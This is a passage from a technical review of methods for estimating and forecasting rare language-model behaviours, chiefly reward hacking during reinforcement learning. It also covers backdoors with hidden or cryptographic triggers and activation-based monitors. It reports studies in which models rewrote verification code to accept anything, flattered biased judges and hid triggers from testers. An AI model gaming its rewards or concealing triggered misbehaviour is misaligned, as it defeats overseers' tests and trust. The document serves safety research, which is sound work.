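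| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. In one, a user who had wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund instead asked for help to proceed legally. These requests test whether a model refuses, which can depend on a single word. Reward exploits in coding may be less sensitive to wording, but a developer can't assume that an estimate for one version of a problem holds for another.

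### Random inputs to a small transformer

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token. The model always outputs its top token, so all the randomness is in the prompt. Parulekar and Liu later applied splitting to the same task. The framework also covers randomly sampled outputs because the random numbers that select the tokens can count as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) pointed out in *Low probability estimation*.

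They compared four methods. Two use importance sampling over inputs:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target token's logit. It measures each token's effect with gradients, averaged over sampled inputs, and treats every position as independent.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) multiplies each input's probability by exp(target logit/T), where T is a tuning constant. This is the reward-tilted distribution with inputs in place of outputs. A Markov chain samples from it by replacing one token at a time, so the method can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

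The other two extrapolate from the model's activations and need no input that triggers the target:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) collects the 65,536 activation vectors from which the model computes its logits. It splits each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the 4.3 billion combinations in which the target comes out on top. A sorting step avoids checking each pair.
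- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads the probability from its tail.

QLD assumes that the two parts of the vector are independent. If they are and each contributes equally to the target's success, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples to estimate a probability p, or about 32,000 when p is 10^-9. If only one part matters, pairing gives no advantage.

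The inputs came from distributions of independent tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish words. Each method could make about 65,536 model calls per estimate, too few for plain sampling to find targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The loss for an estimate q of the true probability p was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of 1.5.

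| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach on average, with ITGIS best on the smallest model and MHIS best on the larger two. Wu and Hilton think larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. The ranking varied between distributions, and QLD beat MHIS on Spanish text with the four-layer model. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, so its main weakness was the independence assumption.

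The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton first adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which made the many estimates of zero usable. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, QLD, an activation method, became the strongest alternative to their own splitting method. In their tests, QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

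None of these tests involves realistic prompts or long outputs. Wu and Hilton suggest generating inputs with a second model and defining complex events by a judge's answer, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the code. Both suggestions would suit reward exploits, but ITGIS as they defined it requires independent input tokens.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Extrapolation can replace some of the sampling when a developer has tested far fewer prompts than the model will see. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest values of p(x) in a small sample to predict the highest value in a much larger one. They convert each probability to a score,

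$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big),$$

which rises with p(x). For many distributions, extreme-value theory implies that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s is close to a straight line when s is large:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi > s) \approx a\,s + b.$$

To forecast the worst of n prompts, they fit a and b to the ten highest scores, set the left-hand side to ln(1/n), and solve for s.

Suppose the line fitted to a sample of 1,000 problems puts p(x) at 10^-6 for the top 1% and 10^-4 for the top 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of p(x) has shrunk by a third, from -6 to -4, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast for p(x) is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 problems and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

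The main tests covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To save computation, the researchers mostly used the probability of one harmful sentence as p(x). They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p(x) among up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the actual value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

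A more relevant forecast for training is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce the behaviour. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the line stays straight beyond the highest observed scores. A rare feature of the prompts can break the second assumption. If one coding problem in 10,000 accidentally includes the expected answers, a sample of 1,000 problems has a 90% chance of containing no such problems. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary problems and contain no information about the faulty ones. Training in effect breaks the first assumption, because p(x) changes whenever the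 model does.

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from their estimated probabilities, but without fitting a curve. If a share F of the tested prompts have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. With F = 99%, for example, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above τ. The calculation assumes that the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. It also can't be used to extrapolate beyond the sample, because the forecast is zero for every n if no tested prompt exceeds τ.

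A test of the method used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. But the unseen set was only slightly more than twice as large as the set used to predict it. Each request also had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost certainly puts some version of every request in both sets. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of the same requests, but not for new requests.

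### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate between two models instead of between prompts. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed, and mix the two models' logits at each token. A setting α runs from 0 for the unsafe version to 1 for the original. The method, Logit Path Extrapolation, has three steps:

1. Start near α = 1 and lower α in steps of 0.05 until at least half of ten answers are harmful.
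2. Move back towards 1, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none is harmful.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the harmful share and extend it to α = 1.

If 30% of answers are harmful at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7, the line gives 3 × 10^-5 for the original model.

The "30× Fewer Rollouts" in the post's title refers to telling prompts apart, not to measuring their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts and divided them by whether they produced any in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but the proposal distribution in that comparison was the unsafe model at full strength, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights stable.

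The method depends on the line staying straight up to α = 1, which Pernice and Aranguri observed but did not derive. A second way of producing the behaviour would bend the line. Suppose the original model also gives harmful answers at a rate of 10^-3 through a mechanism that removing refusals doesn't affect. At the settings used for the fit, these answers would be too rare to notice, and the estimate of 3 × 10^-5 would be more than 30 times too low. To apply the method to a reward exploit, a developer would need a variant of the base model that exploits often and in the same ways as the base model.

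### Hidden triggers

All the sampling methods need to find at least some examples of the event, and a trigger can be deliberately hard to find. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Changing the dates in its input may not be enough, because a capable model could detect other inconsistencies and infer that someone is testing it. Cryptographic triggers can be harder still to find. A cryptographic hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a model could misbehave only on inputs with a particular hash, and testers would be unable to produce one.

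ARC responds that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example. For instance, nobody can feasibly find an input to the hash function SHA-256 that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating outputs as random. In the 2032 case, a tester who couldn't write a convincing newspaper from the future could still randomize the names and events they were unsure of, so that some combinations might convince the model. They could then estimate the probability of misbehaviour over the whole distribution.

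ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds a reason to prefer activation methods, even though they scored worse than importance sampling. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a catastrophe. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which needs examples of the failure. An estimate based on activations could provide a training signal without such examples.

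This plan has two serious difficulties. First, the distribution must make the trigger likely enough to affect training, and testers probably can't write down such a distribution for a trigger like the prime factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. Second, the estimate may depend on facts that the model's weights don't contain. For example, when misbehaviour requires three features that each occur in one prompt in 1,000, its probability is 10^-9 if the features are independent and 10^-3 if they always occur together.

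Hilton partly concedes the objection. ARC conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on reasoning about the model's structure can do at least as well, but someone may first need to give that method information about the structure, such as the presence of a hidden backdoor. When a listener objected that real threats would involve long interactions and outside tools, Hilton agreed that handling them "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

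The positive results so far are for networks with random weights. By October 2025, ARC had a method that beat sampling on a one-layer random network. Parulekar and Liu describe later work by Wu and others that outperformed sampling on wide random networks, including for some low-probability events. Trained models are harder because a method has to find and use the structure that training created.

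The objection is weaker for exploits that emerge in training, because a trigger that never appears in a run's prompts cannot produce an exploit for the run to reinforce. The objection could still matter after deployment, when the model receives prompts its developers didn't choose.

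## Whether the estimates predict reward hacking in training

Several research groups have measured, before or early in training, how likely a model is to exploit its reward, and compared the result with what happened later. When an exploit already appears in about one answer in 100, these measurements can predict which exploit will take over first and roughly when. For exploits too rare to measure by counting, the evidence comes mainly from one experiment, in which the trend of the estimates was informative but their size was badly wrong.

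### Estimates from prefilled reasoning

EleutherAI estimates the exploit probability p by writing the first few words of the model's reasoning for it. The words lead towards an exploit, and the model completes the rest of the answer. For a set T of problems, with m attempts at each, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(z_i \mid x)}{g(z_i \mid x)},$$

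where $z_i$ is the prefilled text and $\Phi(y_i)$ is 1 if the finished answer is an exploit. The importance weight compares the prefill's probability under the tested model, π, with its probability under the source of the prefills, g. It covers only the prefill because the tested model writes everything after it.

The prefills come from a *donor*, a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits that contain no reasoning. The donor's own reasoning should therefore stay close to the original model's style. When it reasons before answering, it still exploits in about 34% of cases. At the first checkpoint, five-word prefills from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the tested model and led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Prefills by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits in 0.5%. Donor prefills of 100 words raised the exploit rate to 18.6%, but their average log-probability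 was −145.9.

The test problems came from djinn, EleutherAI's collection of coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. One grader, for example, lets the submitted program supply its own checking function. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on some types of exploit and measured how often it used other types. Fine-tuning took less compute and was more predictable than reinforcement learning, but it used no KL penalty and involved no search for rewards.

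| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-4 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-3 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-3 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-2 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The estimates approached the counted rates only once exploits were common enough to count easily. The last three estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the counted rate rose.

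The early estimates were too low mainly because the prefills described deliberate exploits, while most early exploits were accidental. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 counted exploits had reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The weights also did not correct for EleutherAI keeping only prefills from donor answers that exploited, but a check on some of the problems suggested that this changed the weights by at most about 25%.

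The method may work better for exploits that are hard to produce by accident. Four of the more complicated types never appeared in the counts before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, their combined estimate was 8.1 × 10^-4 and the counted rate was 9.9 × 10^-4, though the counted rate probably rests on only about four exploits. The earlier estimates for these types ranged from 1.7 × 10^-12 to 7.4 × 10^-5. The counts cannot test them, because zero exploits in roughly 4,000 attempts is consistent with any rate up to about 8 × 10^-4.

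EleutherAI also tested whether the trend in the estimates predicts later hacking. For each exploit type, it fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would pass 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that an exploit type that passes 10% has a steeper slope than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With Claude's prefills, it was 0.27 with two and 0.52 with three.

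The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Six cases passed 10% and ten didn't, but eight of those ten came from control training on unrelated data. Of the 60 pairs that determine the AUC, only 12 compare two exploit types within the exploit-trained model. The result shows that the method can distinguish a model trained to exploit from one that wasn't, but it gives little evidence about whether a particular reinforcement learning run will produce exploits.

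### How many answers a run needs to find an exploit

As in best-of-n sampling, a run that samples N answers at the base rate has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^N of finding at least one exploit. The runs by Lyu and colleagues sampled 76,800 answers each, in 300 steps of 256. For a run of that size:

| p | Expected exploits | Chance of at least one | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 77 | almost 100% | 3,000 |
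| 10^-4 | 7.7 | 99.95% | 30,000 |
| 10^-5 | 0.77 | 54% | 300,000 |
| 10^-6 | 0.077 | 7.4% | 3 million |
| 10^-9 | 0.00008 | 0.008% | 3 billion |

In the running example, where p is 10^-6, the exploit would therefore not appear in about 93% of runs of this size. A developer who trains many models is more likely to see it in at least one run. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues recorded contain 19.3 million answers, about 59,000 per run. An exploit with p = 10^-6 would have a 6% chance of appearing in a typical run, but would appear about 19 times across all of them.

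An error as large as EleutherAI's at the first checkpoint would make such a forecast useless. The estimated rate implies a 0.02% chance of any exploit in 76,800 answers, but the counted rate implies about 22 exploits.

Finding an exploit once doesn't mean training will make it common. When Lyu and colleagues trained the base model without first teaching it the patterns, it produced five exploit answers, which led to no further exploitation. About eight would be expected at the base rate, so there is no sign that training amplified the patterns. The run had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain this.

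### Which exploit takes over first

In the runs where Lyu and colleagues taught the model the patterns, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the model. After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, they measured how often the model produced each pattern (its *propensity*) and how often the judge accepted that pattern as correct (the false-positive rate). The product of the two is p for that pattern. Multiplying p by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, which they call *exposure*.

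An exploitation event occurred when a pattern's exploit rate was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. In all 12 main runs with an event, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it was highest on neither factor.

The AUC for predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. The false-positive rate probably predicted this well by itself because the largest seeding dose was only 13 times the smallest, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from almost zero to about 90%. Natural propensities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so measuring them would probably matter more in ordinary training.

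Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before six further runs that seeded only two patterns each. In one run, the first pattern was claiming authority for the answer, such as by mentioning the model's "advanced algorithms". The model did this in 2.13% of answers and the judge accepted 61% of such claims, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The judge accepted the other pattern more often, 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of 1.35. They predicted that the first pattern would be exploited first, at around step 82, within a range of 44 to 153, and it was, at step 60. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first, and this happened within the predicted range of steps.

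However, exposure doesn't predict which exploit will be most common at the end of training. In three of the six runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, so it earned above-average rewards once the first had become common.

The number of steps before an event was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. This fits the idea that a pattern needs a few hundred rewards before its frequency rises sharply. In the main runs, each pattern that had an event had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 (a p of about 0.75%) had an event in these runs. Extending the formula to p = 10^-6, almost four orders of magnitude beyond the data, would put the event after more than a million steps, although the first exploit should appear within about 4,000.

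Training can also amplify a behaviour from a much lower rate. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company rewarded Llama-3.2-1B for including a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, without telling the model:

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
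| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100. At its starting rate, only about 20 of the answers in 100 steps of 128 would contain the word. The learning rate was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used, which may explain why the word became common after fewer rewards. The starting frequency is also uncertain, because all the frequencies are consistent with counts from 640 answers, in which case "Tuesday" would have appeared only once.

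Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly, but that no level of rarity makes them safe. But "Tuesday" was about 1,600 times as common as the exploit in the running example. With p = 10^-6, 100 such steps would have only about a 1% chance of producing the exploit even once.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also found that some exploits failed to emerge. They gave a judge one of four known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and used it to train Qwen3-4B on two tasks. Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did not emerge in the other two because the rewarded behaviour was rare in those tasks.

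In the six runs with hacking, it tended to begin sooner when the biased feature was more strongly associated with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association by dividing the odds of the feature in successful answers by its odds in failures. When this ratio was about 0.5, hacking began after step 450. When it was slightly above 1, hacking began around step 68 in one run and 116 in another. The rank correlation between the ratio and the starting step was −0.83, but six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly. Hacking may start sooner at higher ratios because training on the real task also reinforces a feature that tends to occur in good answers.

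### Why the starting rate doesn't determine the timing

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, all the events occurred on hard problems. Some patterns on easy problems stayed rare despite exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, compared with roughly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. An estimate of p doesn't measure how much competition the exploit will face from honest answers.

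Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to take the rest of the training recipe into account. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will solve the problem, hack it or do neither. Each simulated step draws outcomes from these probabilities, gives each outcome an advantage like GRPO's, and updates the probabilities for all problems. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

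$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t,$$

where Δ is the change in a behaviour's log-odds since the start of training and η is proportional to the learning rate. The coefficients A and b depend on the sampled outcomes and on parameters that SimHack learns from real runs. Through them, a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely.

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight different recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. SimHack's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For one recipe, both methods had zero error, probably because no run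 reached onset and each was assigned the final step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

SimHack can also help choose a safer training setup. Deng and colleagues used it to select four new orderings of the problems. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier, and using more answers per problem could do the same.

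SimHack needs reference runs with the same problems and the same loophole, so it cannot predict an exploit that did not appear in those runs. It also needs a starting hack rate for every problem. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, and used a small positive value wherever the measured rate was zero. If p were 10^-6 on every problem, a million answers would contain about one exploit, and almost every starting rate would be this arbitrary value. Importance sampling could provide better estimates of these rates.

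### How supervised data changes the starting rate

Reinforcement learning often follows supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, and a few exploits in those answers can change the outcome. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a file with the code that checks the solution. The model had to return files containing its solution and the checking code, so it could also edit the check. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

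The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The models' hacking rate was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised it to more than 80% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

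The cheating examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without the fine-tuning, instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

A developer therefore has to estimate p after fine-tuning, on the model that will enter reinforcement learning. A model that copied the fine-tuning data exactly would cheat in about three of every 256 answers, more than the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw an event. But the starting rate doesn't fully explain whether a model learns to hack, since Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and never did. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may explain the difference.

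### Early signs in reasoning and activations

Other researchers look for signs that a model understands an exploit before using it regularly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones, and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Their score is the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well, according to two judge models.

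The score reached 0.35 at around step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached 25%, but the size of this lead depends on the two thresholds. Comparing checkpoints with similar hack rates gives stronger evidence that the score contained information the current hack rate didn't. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

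The researchers also switched training to a reward based on the full tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues link this quick return to the ability that the score measures. But the model was still hacking in 3% of answers, which is a high starting rate, and according to Lyu and colleagues' results, that alone would make a quick return likely.

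The model's internal activations showed signs of hacking slightly earlier than its answers did. However, Beigi and colleagues found the relevant directions in the activations using a checkpoint from step 200, when hacking was already common. A developer could not have computed these directions at the start of that run and would have needed directions from an earlier run.

The share of hacked solutions that the model defended as correct in its reasoning fell from 82% early in training, at step 40, to 14% at step 200. The high early share is consistent with EleutherAI's finding that early exploits mostly looked accidental, so a monitor or proposal designed to find deliberate cheating could miss them.

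*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that while a model is writing an answer, signs of hacking often appear in its activations before they appear in the final output. This signal could be used to stop an exploit before the model finishes writing it. It might also provide the measure of progress that splitting needs, if it appears early enough and the splitting run reaches answers that trigger it. The experiments cover a single benchmark and fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the signal predicts hacking later in a reinforcement learning run.

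### What these runs show about the KL limit

The KL limit is a theorem, so no training run can violate it. Experiments could show how closely real training approaches it, but that requires measuring the starting probability, the final exploit rate and the KL divergence D in the same run. These studies compare exploit rates over time without measuring D.

| Work | Training | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
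| EleutherAI | Supervised fine-tuning | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | GRPO | None |
| Deng and colleagues | GRPO | β = 0.001 by default, 0.01 in some runs |
| Khalifa and colleagues | GRPO | No coefficient listed |
| Beigi and colleagues | GRPO | Not stated |
| Prime Intellect | Reinforcement learning | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | GRPO | Objective described as KL-regularized |

Even Deng and colleagues' KL penalties were far too weak to suppress a rare exploit at the optimum. In their setup, an exploit earns 3 points more than a program that runs but fails the tests. At β = 0.01, the reward-tilted distribution multiplies the odds of an exploit by e^300, or about 10^130. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, exploits would make up most of the optimum's outputs unless p were below 10^-130. With p = 10^-6, limiting exploits to half of the outputs would require a β of about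 0.22. If exploits with a small p stayed rare in these runs, it was probably because they weren't sampled during training or weren't reinforced enough.

Given the exploit rates before and after training, the limit can still be used to calculate the minimum KL divergence between the two models. EleutherAI's counted exploit rate rose from 2.9 × 10^-4 at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last, which requires a divergence of at least 4.3 nats per answer on average. If the starting rate is instead the importance-sampling estimate of 3.0 × 10^-9, the minimum is 11.3 nats. A developer who relied on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that a budget of 5 nats ruled out a 61% exploit rate.

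A direct test could use an exploit that the base model produces often enough to count. With p = 10^-3 and a reward difference of 1, the predicted threshold is β = 0.145 on problems the model cannot solve honestly. Researchers could train at several values of β above and below this threshold, with a correctly implemented penalty, and measure D and the exploit rate in each run. Even at the base rate, a run of 76,800 answers would contain about 77 exploits, so a low final rate could not be explained by the model never finding the exploit.
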